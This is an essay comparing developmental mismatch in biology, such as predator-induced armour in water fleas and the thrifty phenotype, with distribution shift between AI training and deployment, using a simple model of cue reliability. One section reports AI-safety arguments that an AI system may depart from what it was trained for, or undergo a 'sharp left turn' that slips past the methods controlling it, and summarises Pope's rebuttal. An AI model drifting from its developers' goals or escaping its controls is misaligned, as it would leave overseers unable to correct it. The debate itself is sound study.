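# When training mispredicts deployment: lessons from the biology of developmental mismatch

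## What is developmental mismatch, and what corresponds to it in AI?

Developmental mismatch is a poor fit between an organism and its environment that arises when cues early in life shape the organism for conditions it does not later encounter. Biologists use the idea to explain wasted effort in animals and, more contentiously, some human disease. Similarly, training data shape an AI system's behaviour, and people then use the system in a world that may differ from those data.

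The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long, is a standard example. Phantom midge larvae eat young fleas and release chemicals into the water. Flea embryos react to these chemicals while still in the mother's brood pouch. *Gene up-regulation in response to predator kairomones in the water flea* explains that after birth they grow small spikes on the back of the head, called neckteeth, which make them harder to catch. In *Ontogenetic Sequence of Differential Gene Expression in Predator‐Induced Daphnia pulex*, Rozenberg, Weiss and colleagues (2026) kept mothers from a single clone either in clean water or in water containing the midge chemicals. Only the young in the treated water grew neckteeth, and since all the young had the same genes, the difference came from the water.

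If an armoured flea ends up in a pond without midges, its armour is useless, and the resources used to grow it could have gone into offspring.

The flea's genotype is the set of genes it carries, and its phenotype is its observable form, physiology and behaviour. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different conditions. The midge chemical is a cue, something an organism meets early that carries information about conditions that will matter later. A cue's reliability is how accurately it indicates those conditions. Fitness is reproductive success. Realised fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually has, while expected fitness is the average number that individuals of its type would have across all the conditions their population meets.

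A predictive adaptive response is a developmental change made early in life that benefits the organism only if a forecast of later conditions is right. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, note that everyone in the field talks about prediction this way without attributing intentions to embryos. Some lasting effects of early life are not forecasts. A starved embryo may develop worse organs and do worse than its well-fed siblings wherever it lives. Biologists call this a developmental constraint, or the silver spoon effect when they are looking at the benefits of a good start.

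*Uncovering Ultrastructural Defences in Daphnia magna* lists four conditions that must hold for armour grown only in response to predators to evolve: predation varies unpredictably and is sometimes heavy, a reliable signal indicates it, the defence works, and the defence does more harm than good when predators are absent. These conditions also make mismatch a risk. Plasticity is useful only where predators are sometimes absent and armour is then harmful, so a water flea that misreads the signal will be worse off.

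### From thrifty genes to thrifty bodies

"Mismatch" refers to two ideas that developed separately. The older one is adaptive lag, in which the environment changes faster than natural selection can follow. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel used it to explain type 2 diabetes. His "thrifty genotype" hypothesis held that genes for storing fat and sparing energy helped people survive food shortages but became harmful once food was plentiful. The genetic evidence is still limited and mixed. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* cites a search of 115 genetic variants linked to obesity that found no sign of past selection for thrift, while *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* cites a 2020 study of one region of chromosome 2 that is consistent with Neel's idea. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* calls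 the hypothesis's usefulness for modern health unresolved, which seems fair.

The newer idea attributes the thrift to conditions in the womb rather than to genes. *Which environments matter in studies of early life developmental plasticity?* (Kuzawa, 2018) recounts that in 1989 the British epidemiologist David Barker and colleagues reported that the risk of heart disease was highest among people born small and thin. This was surprising because doctors thought of heart disease as a disease of excess. In 1992 Hales and Barker proposed the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, which holds that a poorly nourished fetus develops a metabolism suited to scarcity, raising the risk of diabetes if the child grows up amid plenty. According to *Current Thoughts on Maternal Nutrition and Fetal Programming of the Metabolic Syndrome*, the hypothesis grew out of a study of 468 men, in which diabetes and its precursor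 were steadily rarer among those who had weighed more at birth and at one year.

Vaag, Grunnet and colleagues (2012), in *The thrifty phenotype hypothesis revisited*, recall that the proposal first met "great scepticism" and that later work on people and animals confirmed the observations. A fetus short of food may lose insulin-producing cells in the pancreas, either as part of an adjustment to scarcity or as plain damage. Both would produce a link between low birth weight and diabetes, so confirming the observations does not establish which explanation is right. Studies of people exposed to famine before birth provide evidence on this question.

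Neither hypothesis used the word "mismatch" at first. The word entered evolutionary medicine in 1988 as another name for adaptive lag. Patrick Bateson, a Cambridge ethologist, then applied it to the thrifty phenotype. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, date this to 2000, though the two works they cite, a book with Paul Martin and a journal article, appeared in 1999 and 2001. Bateson contrasted a mismatch between genes and environment with one "between body and environment". He also organised a workshop that brought Barker together with behavioural ecologists and specialists in plasticity. The workshop led to a 2004 paper in *Nature*, after which the term spread rapidly through medical research on early life. In 2008, Kuzawa named the mismatch between body and environment "developmental mismatch".

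### What counts as a mismatch

Griffiths and Bourrat offer a schema that fits every biological use of the word. It needs a phenotype *P*, an actual environment *A*, a reference environment *R*, and a measure of performance *f*, usually fitness. There is a mismatch when

*f*(*P*, *A*) < *f*(*P*, *R*),

that is, when the same phenotype does worse where it is than it would in the reference environment. For the flea, *P* is a body with neckteeth, *A* is a pond without midges, *R* is a pond with them, and *f* is the number of offspring.

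The inequality alone counts too many cases as mismatch. If a tree falls on one of two identical animals, that animal does worse than its twin, but Bourrat and Griffiths remark that nobody would call this a mismatch, because the animal's phenotype had no systematic connection with the tree. The choice of *R* also matters. They reject a proposal to use the best possible environment as the reference. Most plants would grow better with more nitrogen, so every rainforest would then count as mismatched to the poor soil it evolved on.

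Mismatch takes three forms, distinguished by what went wrong and when. Simple evolutionary mismatch concerns traits that develop in much the same way in all normal conditions. Neel's thrifty genotype is one example, and another comes from a hypothesis about appetite. Humans and many other animals seem to eat until they have had enough protein, so when protein makes up less of their food, they eat more of everything else. If protein's share of energy falls from 14 to 12.5 per cent, they must eat 14 per cent more fat and carbohydrate to get the same amount of protein. This rule did little harm when fatty, sugary, low-protein food was rare. According to the hypothesis, it helps to make people obese now that such food is everywhere. The details of human obesity remain unsettled, and Bourrat and Griffiths offer the case as an illustration.

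In simple developmental mismatch, the environment is normal and the organism has a good rule for reading cues, but the cues are imperfect. Suppose midges are present nine times in ten when a flea embryo detects their chemicals. A flea that always grows armour in response to that cue will waste its armour one time in ten, but there may be no better rule. Even if the rule maximises expected fitness, a flea that grows armour needlessly still has low realised fitness.

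Evolutionary developmental mismatch is more serious because it affects many individuals at once. It occurs when the world has changed and a cue no longer predicts what it used to. Griffiths and Bourrat give the example of infant formula. Babies form taste preferences partly from flavours in milk. Formula lacks the taste of vegetables, so a child who learns to avoid unfamiliar flavours will avoid vegetables. The learning mechanism works as it always did, but it now gives the wrong result for a whole population of babies.

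The thrifty phenotype can fall under either developmental heading. Some fetuses receive a misleading signal about food even in a stable world, and most do when a country grows rich within a generation. A researcher can therefore learn very little about the cause from a single mismatched adult, but can distinguish the two causes by the rate of mismatch. Errors occur at the rate the cue's reliability predicts if the world is stable, and more often if it has changed.

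### Training, deployment and distribution shift

Most modern AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deployment is the use of the trained model on real tasks. Developers usually keep the weights fixed during deployment, though they may train the model further and release a new version.

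Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer. The data then follow a joint distribution that factors into two parts:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*).

The part *p*(*x*) describes which inputs turn up, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes which answers go with them. Either can change. Suppose a company trained a spam filter on English mail. If customers start writing in Portuguese, the inputs have changed, but what counts as spam has not. If instead banks start sending honest messages in wording that only fraudsters used before, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, built the second kind of change into a training task. Each of 1,623 types of handwritten character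 has a hidden label of 0 or 1, which can flip from one training step to the next while the pictures stay the same.

A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is the closer analogue of evolutionary developmental mismatch, in which a cue persists but what it predicts changes. Such a change is also harder to detect, because the inputs themselves look normal.

Distribution shift is a change in the data, and it counts as a mismatch only if it makes the model perform worse. Bourrat and Griffiths make the corresponding point about a mouse in a house with no cats. Its traits for escaping cats go unused, but the mouse is better off. Likewise, a model that meets easier inputs than it trained on has undergone a shift without performing worse. Developmental constraint also has a counterpart in AI. A model trained on wrongly labelled data will probably do badly everywhere, even on correctly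 labelled examples of exactly the kind of input it trained on, so its poor performance isn't caused by a change in the world.

In-weight learning stores a solution in a model's weights during training, while in-context learning works out a solution from examples or information in the current input, or prompt, without changing the weights. A language model that names the capital of Peru unaided uses its weights. If it is given five words of an invented language with their translations and asked to translate a sixth that follows the same pattern, it has to use the prompt. Whatever it works out from the prompt is lost once the prompt is gone, unless something outside the weights saves it.

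### Two ways to draw the comparison

One can compare training with evolution or with early life, and the same biological terms then refer to different parts of an AI system.

Ku and colleagues compare evolution to the training of transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. The trained weights correspond to the genotype, the prompt to the cue, and the output to the phenotype. In-context learning corresponds to plasticity, because one set of weights yields different answers depending on the prompt, just as one flea genotype yields armour or no armour depending on the water.

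The parallel between evolution and machine learning is more than verbal. In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) simulated the evolution of gene networks that turn an embryonic pattern into an adult one. They selected the networks for three target patterns in turn, out of a family of sixteen, and then tested whether the evolved networks could produce other members of the family. A network that can produce only its past targets closely resembles an over-fitted model in machine learning, which matches its training examples so exactly that it fails on new ones. Conditions that reduce over-fitting in machine learning also made the evolved networks more general.

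The analogy between training and evolution fits less well on timescale. A prompt acts within seconds and doesn't change the weights, so its best counterpart in biology is a reversible response, such as the armour of some water fleas. *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* describes experiments on another species, *Daphnia cucullata*, whose protective helmets shrank when the experimenters removed the predator chemicals. But exposed mothers also bore helmeted young that had never encountered the chemicals, and a prompt alone has no such lasting effect.

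If we treat training as early life, the analogy again includes a lasting commitment. The training data are the early cues, the fixed weights are the body that grew in response to them, and deployment is adulthood. The network's architecture and training procedure, which developers choose, take the role of the genotype. However, natural selection tuned the flea's response over many generations, in which some fleas that detected midges went on to meet them and others did not. A model's training procedure has no such history unless developers check how earlier models performed in use and adjust the procedure accordingly. Without that feedback, a close fit to the training data works if deployment resembles those data, but it isn't a forecast that deployment will. Developers can also train a model again, whereas an adult animal can't repeat its early development.

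| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as early life |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Trained weights | Architecture and training procedure |
| Cue | Prompt | Training data |
| Phenotype | Output for a given prompt | Behaviour of the trained model |
| Plasticity | In-context learning | Change during training, plus any adaptability left afterwards |
| Conditions that test the phenotype | The task the prompt belongs to | Deployment |

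Comparing training to evolution is the right way to study when a model relies on its weights and when on its prompt. Comparing training to early life suits most of the other questions about mismatch: how far to trust an early cue, whether organisms really forecast adulthood, what we can learn from mismatch disease, how weather models cope with a changed climate, and how AI agents manage work unlike their training tasks. Understanding the drawbacks of staying adaptable requires both comparisons, because a model can adapt through its prompt or through further training, and the drawbacks differ. Both are also needed to study how to prepare for a world that nobody can foresee.

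### The objection to evolution analogies

Comparisons between evolution and AI are contested. Some writers on AI safety have argued that evolution selected humans for reproduction, that modern humans pursue many other things, and that an AI system may similarly depart from what its developers trained it to do. They have also used human history to support the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that controlled its behaviour stop working. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects both inferences.

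Pope's central point is that a genome sets up a learner rather than containing a person's behaviour. Most of the learning happens during the person's life. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. When people die, what they learned is lost unless culture has passed it on. People alive now are new learners who grew up on modern data, rather than learners who were trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore, in Pope's phrase, different "training runs". The AI equivalent would be to run the same training code on a new dataset and find that the new model behaves differently from the old one. That result would be unsurprising, and it would be little help in predicting what one trained model will do when its inputs change.

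This is a strong objection to arguments from evolutionary mismatch. Someone with Neel's thrifty genes who becomes diabetic in a rich country may have had plenty of food from the start, so that only their genes were shaped by an earlier environment. Still, selecting for a proxy can go wrong wherever the proxy diverges from the real goal, however many layers of learning lie between selection and behaviour. Human evolution is one example. That is a reason to look for the same failure in AI systems, but it doesn't show how often to expect it.

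Ku and colleagues also draw on evolution, but the objection barely applies to their work. They take a prediction from biology about when transformers will use their prompts and test it on transformers, so their results don't depend on what happened to humans.

Developmental mismatch escapes Pope's objection for a more basic reason. *Two Different Mismatches* places it at the level of the individual, between the environment of a person's childhood and that of the same person's adult life. For example, a water flea may detect midges early in life and later swim in a pond without them, or a baby with a low birth weight may have diabetes at sixty. Pope says an analogy would need this sequence, in which a system takes shape in one environment and then meets another. He considers learning within a human lifetime a much better guide to AI than evolution.

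The comparison still has two limits. First, people keep learning throughout their lives, as Pope also stresses, so the comparison with a model whose weights are fixed holds better for traits like the number of insulin-producing cells than for habits or opinions. Second, evolutionary developmental mismatch is partly evolutionary. The rule by which a baby turns the flavours in milk into lasting tastes came from ancestors who never encountered formula, and Pope's objection holds for that inherited rule. It doesn't apply to the child, who acquires tastes in the first months and keeps them afterwards.

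## When should an early cue be trusted?

An early cue can mislead an organism in two ways. It may be a poor indicator of current conditions, or it may be accurate but conditions may change before the organism grows up. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* (Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall, 2019) treats these as separate problems. A cue can be wrong even in a stable environment. And accurate information about this year's weather doesn't help an animal that will breed in three years if the weather then is unrelated to the weather now.

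A field study of Assamese macaques shows how a cue can reflect present conditions without predicting later ones. Stress hormones in pregnant monkeys varied with current conditions, so a fetus could have learned something from them about the world outside. But the researchers found almost no autocorrelation in rainfall or food abundance, meaning that the state of either at one time barely predicted its state later. The hormones therefore carried almost no information about the rain or food the young monkey would meet as an adult.

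### A model with one cue

A simple model shows how much weight to give an early cue. Suppose the best amount of armour for a water flea depends on how many midges are about. The early optimum is the best amount for conditions at the start of life, and the adult optimum is the best amount for conditions in adulthood. Both are measured as deviations from the long-run average, scaled to a variance of 1. Their correlation, *r*, is the autocorrelation of the environment over the time the flea takes to grow up.

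The flea cannot observe the early optimum directly. It detects a cue equal to the early optimum plus random noise of variance *s*², so a larger *s*² means a less reliable cue. Its phenotype is *b* times the cue, where the slope *b* is the strength of its response. A flea with *b* = 0 ignores the cue and always grows the average amount of armour. If fitness falls with the square of the distance between phenotype and adult optimum, the best slope is the one that minimises the expected squared error:

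expected error = *b*²(1 + *s*²) − 2*br* + 1.

The first term is the variance of the phenotype, and the last is the variance of the adult optimum. The middle term is the benefit of responding, and it depends only on *r* and *b* because the noise has no connection with adult conditions. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

*b* = *r*/(1 + *s*²), with an expected error of 1 − *r*²/(1 + *s*²).

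If *r* = 0.8 and *s*² = 0.25, the best slope is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 and the expected error is 0.488. A flea that ignores the cue has an expected error of 1, so responding to the cue roughly halves the error.

Even a noise-free cue would reduce the remaining error only from 0.488 to 0.36, because the environment changes between early life and adulthood. An organism can reduce noise by sampling the cue repeatedly. Four independent readings would cut *s*² to a quarter of its value and the error to about 0.40, but no number of readings would bring the error below 0.36.

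The correlation can also be negative, and then the best slope is negative too. Scheiner (2013), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, found in simulations that a negative correlation between the environments of development and selection can produce responses that look maladaptive. For example, animals that prepared for drought after a wet start would seem mistaken to an observer who didn't know that dry years tend to follow wet ones.

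### When the correlation falls

Selection can tune *b* to *r* only if *r* stays about the same for many generations. Suppose the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.2 but the fleas still respond with a slope of 0.64. Their expected error rises to 1.256, which is worse than if they ignored the cue, even though the cue still carries a little information.

| New correlation | Best slope now | Error with the best slope | Error with the old slope, 0.64 |
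|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.968 | 1.256 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.512 |

The old response becomes worse than no response when the new correlation falls below half the old one. To see why, write *r*′ for the new correlation and put the old slope into the formula for the error:

expected error = 1 + *r*(*r* − 2*r*′)/(1 + *s*²).

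For positive *r*, this exceeds 1 exactly when *r*′ is less than *r*/2. The noise affects the size of the error but not the threshold. An outdated slope adds error proportional to the square of its distance from the new best slope. So does a slope of zero, and the two add equal error when the new best slope is halfway between them.

In the previous section's terms, the 0.488 is simple developmental mismatch, and the excess after the change, 1.256 − 0.488 = 0.768, is evolutionary developmental mismatch.

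This excess has two parts. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) makes the same division in a more general version of the model. The cue's loss of predictive power accounts for 0.968 − 0.488 = 0.480, which would remain even if the flea responded with the new best slope. The other 0.288 comes from responding with the old slope. Natural selection could eventually remove the 0.288 by weakening the response, but removing the 0.480 would require a better cue.

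A changed environment can also help. If the correlation rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the error of fleas with the old slope would fall to 0.296. Their response would be slightly too weak for the new environment, but they would still do better than in the old one.

### When all conditions move together

Now suppose the correlation and the noise stay the same but all conditions rise by an amount *d*, so that midges are more common in every pond and at every stage of life. The average cue rises by *d*, and the average phenotype by *b* × *d*. The adult optimum rises by *d*, so the average phenotype falls short of it by (1 − *b*) × *d*.

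With *b* = 0.64 and a move of two standard deviations, the fleas' armour increases by 1.28 and falls short by 0.72. The square of that shortfall, about 0.52, raises the expected error from 0.488 to 1.006. Fleas that ignored the cue would have an error of 5. An outdated response can therefore be very valuable when the whole environment shifts, even though it can be harmful when the correlation collapses.

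The lag arises because the flea discounts extreme signals. Before the environment changed, an unusually strong midge signal was partly noise and partly a temporary rise in midge numbers, so it made sense for the flea to respond to only 64 per cent of it. When a strong signal reflects a lasting change, the same discount leaves the flea with too little armour.

When conditions change, a cue may shift less than the conditions it predicts, or more. McNamara and colleagues give day length as the most prominent cue that does not change at all. A bird that migrates by day length alone will lag by the whole of *d* when spring comes earlier. If instead the cue moves by two units and the adult optimum by only one, a slope of 0.64 overshoots by 0.28, while a slope of 0.5 would be exactly right. McNamara and colleagues point out that, when a cue moves too far, a species whose cue used to be excellent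 may do worse than one whose cue was mediocre, because it responds more strongly to the cue.

### Training data as the cue

The same algebra describes a trained model. The early optimum corresponds to the relation between inputs and correct answers when the training data was collected, and the adult optimum corresponds to that relation in deployment. The noise corresponds to wrong labels and sampling error. The slope *b* measures how closely the model follows its training data.

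Natural selection tuned *b* on adult fleas, but developers usually tune a model by testing it on examples held back from the training data. Those examples come from the same source and period as the training data, so the test can detect noise but not later change. The test therefore favours the slope that would be best if *r* were 1, which in the running example is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

This adds little error while the world is fairly stable. If the true correlation is 0.8, a model with a slope of 0.8 has an error of 0.52, compared with 0.488 for the flea. But the model tolerates a smaller drop in the correlation before it does worse than ignoring the cue. At a correlation of 0.45, a flea with a slope of 0.64 still does better than ignoring the cue, with an error of 0.936, while the model does worse, with an error of 1.08. Developers can remove the difference by testing on data from a later period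 than the training data, which is the closest they can get to selecting on adults.

*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives a similar threshold for ridge regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. With no data, every weight is zero. As data accumulate, the weights approach the relation that held during training. The amount of data therefore acts much like *b*, moving the predictor from ignoring that relation to following it fully.

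They then let the relation change between training and testing. They measure the change by dividing the length of the new set of true weights by the length of the old set, then multiplying by the cosine of the angle between them. This quantity is 1 if nothing has changed. More training data improve performance after the change if the quantity is above one half, and worsen it if the quantity is below one half. If the weights only shrink, they reach this threshold when they have lost half their size. If they only change direction, they reach it at 60 degrees. As in the flea model, noise does not affect the threshold. The exact result assumes that all inputs vary equally and independently, and that the penalty is the best one for the training data.

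In two sets of experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that more data can make a model less accurate when the data differ enough from the test. They first trained small transformers to infer a linear relation from examples in the prompt, then supplied examples that followed one relation and asked for an answer that followed another. Extra examples reduced the error when the two relations were close and increased it when they were far apart. They also trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, then shuffled some features between test images so that these features no longer indicated the right label. When few features remained intact, classifiers trained on more data were less accurate than those trained on less.

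These experiments used artificial shifts and small models, and "no training" is a sensible baseline only for simple predictors. An untrained language model produces gibberish, so nobody deploying a large model will choose between old data and none. The narrower practical lesson is that collecting more data from before the shift reduces error from noise but cannot correct for a changed relation, and it can make a model follow the outdated relation more closely.

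### What the model leaves out

The flea model treats too much armour and too little as equally harmful. Suppose instead that a flea loses one offspring by growing neckteeth it doesn't need, and ten by lacking them when midges are present. The flea should then grow neckteeth whenever the chance of midges exceeds one in eleven. The neckteeth will usually prove unnecessary, but the flea will still have more offspring than one that waits for better evidence. Griffiths and Bourrat mention this logic as the smoke detector principle. A good alarm often goes off without a fire, because a false alarm does little harm. When one error is more harmful than the other, the direction of environmental change also matters. McNamara and colleagues note that if arriving too early kills a migrating bird, an earlier spring may do it little harm, while a later one could be catastrophic.

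Another simplification is the straight-line response, under which even a very weak cue justifies a small adjustment. This doesn't hold when the organism must choose between two distinct forms. Suppose midges are absent from 70 per cent of ponds, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and a flea's cue is right 55 per cent of the time. When the cue indicates midges, the chance that they are present rises from 30 to only about 34 per cent. The flea should therefore grow no armour whatever the cue indicates, which makes the cue useless. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (2022) reports a comparable result from a model in which organisms develop step by step. When one state of the environment was more common than the other and cues were right only 55 per cent of the time, the best strategy was to have no plasticity.

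Most organisms also have more than one cue. Combining cues should usually raise their correlation with the optimum. McNamara and colleagues suggest that organisms should rely on several cues for the activities that matter most. Migrating geese, for instance, use day length and temperature, and the weight they give each cue changes along the route.

Cues can also interact. *Plasticity as a developing trait* (Del Giudice, 2015) simulated organisms that met one cue early and another later, varying the reliability of the cues and the stability of the environment separately. The early cue set how strongly the organism would respond to the later one, rather than setting the phenotype itself. An early cue near the middle of the range favoured a weak response later, and one near either extreme favoured a strong response. In effect, the organism used old information to correct a noisy new reading.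 This correction was most useful when cues were moderately reliable, because a very unreliable early cue adds no information and a very reliable later cue needs no correction.

Sensing more cues also increases exposure to error. *Malaria parasites can optimize transmission investment by sensing two within-host cues* (2025) found that random variation in the host and in the parasite's own development reduced parasites' fitness more when they sensed two cues. A related problem arises in machine learning, because a model learns from many features at once and learns some sooner than others. Nguyen and colleagues show that a model needs more data to learn about features that vary little. If only those features relate differently to the outcome in deployment, adding training data can first improve performance there and then worsen it.

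### How predictable are real environments?

Frankenhuis and colleagues reviewed formal models of early-life effects and found broad agreement about when organisms benefit from using early experience to set the adult phenotype. The environment must vary between generations but stay fairly stable within a lifetime, and the cue must be reasonably reliable. Remaining plastic must also have some disadvantage, or the organism would do better to wait. Organisms should generally give less reliable cues less weight and sample them for longer, unless a lineage uses those cues to spread risk by producing varied offspring.

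Stability within a lifetime depends on how long the lifetime is. Many models assume that each state of the environment depends only on the state one step before. If the correlation over one step is *r*, the correlation over *k* steps is then *r*ᵏ, and the correlation time is

τ = 1/ln(1/*r*).

If the correlation from one year to the next is 0.8, τ is about 4.5 years. Early conditions then correlate with adult conditions at 0.8 for an insect that matures in one year, but at only 0.11 for a mammal that matures in ten. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe τ as the time the system takes to forget its initial condition. This slightly overstates the loss, because a correlation of about 0.37 remains after τ, though very little remains after two or three times as long.

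In real environments, the correlation between past and present conditions often fades more slowly than this formula implies. Ecologists use an exponent β to describe how much of an environment's variation is slow and how much is fast. An environment with β = 0 is white noise, so its past conditions don't help predict its future ones. A larger β means that slow fluctuations dominate. Frankenhuis and colleagues give typical values between 1 and 2 for marine habitats, about 1 for coasts, and between 0.5 and 1 on land. In *Life in fluctuating environments*, Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) calculated a β of 1.58 from thirty years of daily sea-surface temperatures off Norway.

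The sea is more predictable because water stores a lot of heat. In *Global decline in ocean memory over the 21st century*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2022) explain that winds and surface cooling stir the upper ocean into a mixed layer, mostly around 50 metres deep, which changes temperature far more slowly than the air above. The deeper the mixed layer, the more heat it holds and the longer it preserves a warm or cold spell.

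This memory is likely to shorten as the surface warms and the mixed layer becomes shallower. Under a high-emissions scenario, the climate models that Shi and colleagues examined project that the average correlation time will fall from 9.7 months in the late nineteenth century to 7.7 months by the end of this century. By the formula above, that would reduce the correlation over one year from 0.29 to 0.21. A fixed response to last year's temperature would therefore lose value but remain better than none. In the north-east Pacific, though, the projected fall in year-to-year correlation averages about 50 per cent, which would put such a response at the threshold where it stops being worth having.

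Conditions on land often provide weaker cues. Colicchio and Herman (2020), in *Empirical patterns of environmental variation favor adaptive transgenerational plasticity*, analysed 120 years of climate records for more than 480,000 sites across the United States to find out whether an annual plant could usefully prepare its seeds for the conditions it had experienced itself. The average correlation from one year to the next was 0.04 for precipitation, −0.01 for spring temperature and 0.24 for summer temperature. In the flea model, even a noise-free cue with a correlation of 0.24 would reduce the expected error by only 6 per cent. Some of that summer correlation came from long-term warming, and it fell to 0.17 when Colicchio and Herman removed linear trends.

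Local results differ widely from the averages. For precipitation, the best response to the parent's year was positive at 65 per cent of sites and negative at 28 per cent, and the most common best slope was only 0.1. The largest region of negative correlation lay along the south-eastern Gulf coast, where dry years tend to precede wet ones. Plants of the same species may face quite different odds at different sites, so an experiment can correctly find a parental effect in one population and none in another. Animals face the same kind of variation. In a study of roe deer that Frankenhuis and colleagues describe, conditions in the first year of life predicted conditions in the breeding years well at one site and hardly at all at the other.

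Social conditions may be a better guide than weather. Population sizes fluctuate more slowly than physical conditions, with an average β of about 1, although Frankenhuis and colleagues caution that even these amount to white noise over years or decades. Among people, estimates of the correlation between parents' and children's incomes range from 0.15 to 0.65. In a study of British women, socioeconomic position in childhood correlated at about 0.35 with position in adulthood. Childhood position is therefore informative, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in adult position (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

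Researchers seldom measure how well the parents' environment predicts the offspring's in the species they study. Uller, Nakagawa and English (2013), in *Weak evidence for anticipatory parental effects in plants and animals*, combined the results of experiments that tested whether offspring do better when their environment matches their parents'. Any such effects were subtle. Only 7 of the 58 studies gave or cited data on whether the two environments were correlated in the wild. In 2020, *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* still described measurements of predictability across generations as rare. Without these measurements, a negative result could mean either that the organisms failed to use good information or that their ancestors never had any.

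One way around the problem is to control the correlation in the laboratory. *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability* (2023) reports on populations of a salt-tolerant microalga, *Dunaliella salina*, that lived for about 500 generations in salinity that changed twice a week. The average and variance of salinity were the same in every treatment, but the target correlation between one level and the next was 0, −0.5 or 0.9. Differences in plasticity that evolved between the treatments could therefore be traced to predictability.

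## Do organisms really forecast adulthood from early life?

Weather on land often doesn't predict the weather years later very well, yet conditions early in life have lasting effects even on long-lived animals. Biologists explain these effects in three ways.

In an external predictive adaptive response, a young animal uses a cue to the conditions it will mature in and develops to suit them. Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard (2013) liken this to a "weather forecast" in *The evolution of Predictive Adaptive Responses in human life history*. An internal predictive adaptive response instead relies on a forecast of the animal's own body. If a bad start has damaged its body and shortened its likely lifespan, the animal may do best to mature and breed early.

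Under developmental constraint, a bad start in life leaves the adult worse off, with no forecast involved. Natural selection may still have shaped the damage. *Developmental plasticity*, a 2018 review, describes young organisms that make "the best of a bad job" by protecting what they need to survive now, even though this harms their later health.

External forecasting and constraint predict different outcomes in adults. If early conditions only constrain development, a good start should help an animal in both harsh and benign adult conditions. If animals use early conditions to forecast adult ones, those from a harsh start should do better than others when adulthood is harsh, and worse when it is benign.

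That comparison doesn't reveal an internal forecast, because a damaged body is a handicap in any environment. The evidence for an internal forecast is faster growth or earlier breeding after a poor start, since constraint alone would slow growth.

### How stable the world must be

Girls who have a hard childhood tend to mature and have their first child earlier, and either kind of forecast could explain this. Nettle and colleagues simulated human lives to find out when each would be worthwhile. In their model, the risk of death from outside causes fluctuates from year to year. A girl estimates that risk from a noisy cue in her first year, or from the average of the cues in her first five years, and sets her reproductive schedule to match. The simulation compares her estimate with the average risk between ages 16 and 25.

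Girls who used the cue predicted more accurately than girls who assumed the long-run average only if the correlation from one year to the next was about 0.95 or more. The threshold is so high because the correlation weakens over the long wait. Over twenty years, an annual correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.36, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.12.

The exact threshold holds only if the girls take the cue at face value. In the flea model of the previous section, an organism that discounts its cue by the right amount gains something from any positive correlation. But a correlation of 0.12 would reduce its expected error by less than 2 per cent, and even a small disadvantage of plasticity would cancel that gain.

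Internal forecasts, which predict the body's own adult condition, can be useful even in an unstable environment. When Nettle and colleagues modeled early hardship as also damaging the body, early experience was worth using at a lower correlation between conditions over time. With five years of cues and enough damage, using early experience was better than ignoring it, however erratic the environment.

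The Assamese macaques of the previous section offer a test, because their food supply is too erratic for an external forecast to be much use. In *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, Berghänel, Heistermann and colleagues (2016) followed 17 infants in Thailand, estimating their growth from photographs and recording when each infant first showed each of 18 motor skills. Infants whose mothers had higher levels of stress hormones during pregnancy grew faster, but they acquired motor skills later and seemed to have weaker immunity during an outbreak of eye infection.

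The internal-forecast hypothesis predicts this fast growth at the expense of other qualities. But the study followed only 17 infants and ended before any of them was two years old. Females of this species mature at five or six, so nobody yet knew whether the fast growers would leave more offspring.

### Crickets and worms

The clearest cases of external forecasting involve short waits. Storm and Lima (2010) put some egg-carrying fall field crickets in a terrarium with a wolf spider that preys on them, and kept others away from spiders. Why Evolution Is True's *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010) adds that the females came from a laboratory stock, and that the researchers fed the spiders until they were full and covered their fangs, so they could not eat the crickets.

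When the young crickets later encountered chemical traces of the spider, those with exposed mothers were more likely to stay still. According to Scienceline, they were also more likely to survive an encounter with a real spider. Constraint doesn't easily explain this, since a frightened mother should, if anything, produce weaker young. It was unknown how the mothers passed on the warning, but National Geographic's *Crickets forewarn their offspring about predators before they're born* suggested hormones in the eggs or chemical tags on the DNA.

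Nettle and colleagues point out that a forecast works here because the cue is highly reliable. The mother has met the spider herself, and her young face the same danger in the same place only a few days later. However, the survival result applies only where spiders are present. A full test of forecasting would also compare the young where there are no spiders and crickets that often freeze should lose feeding time.

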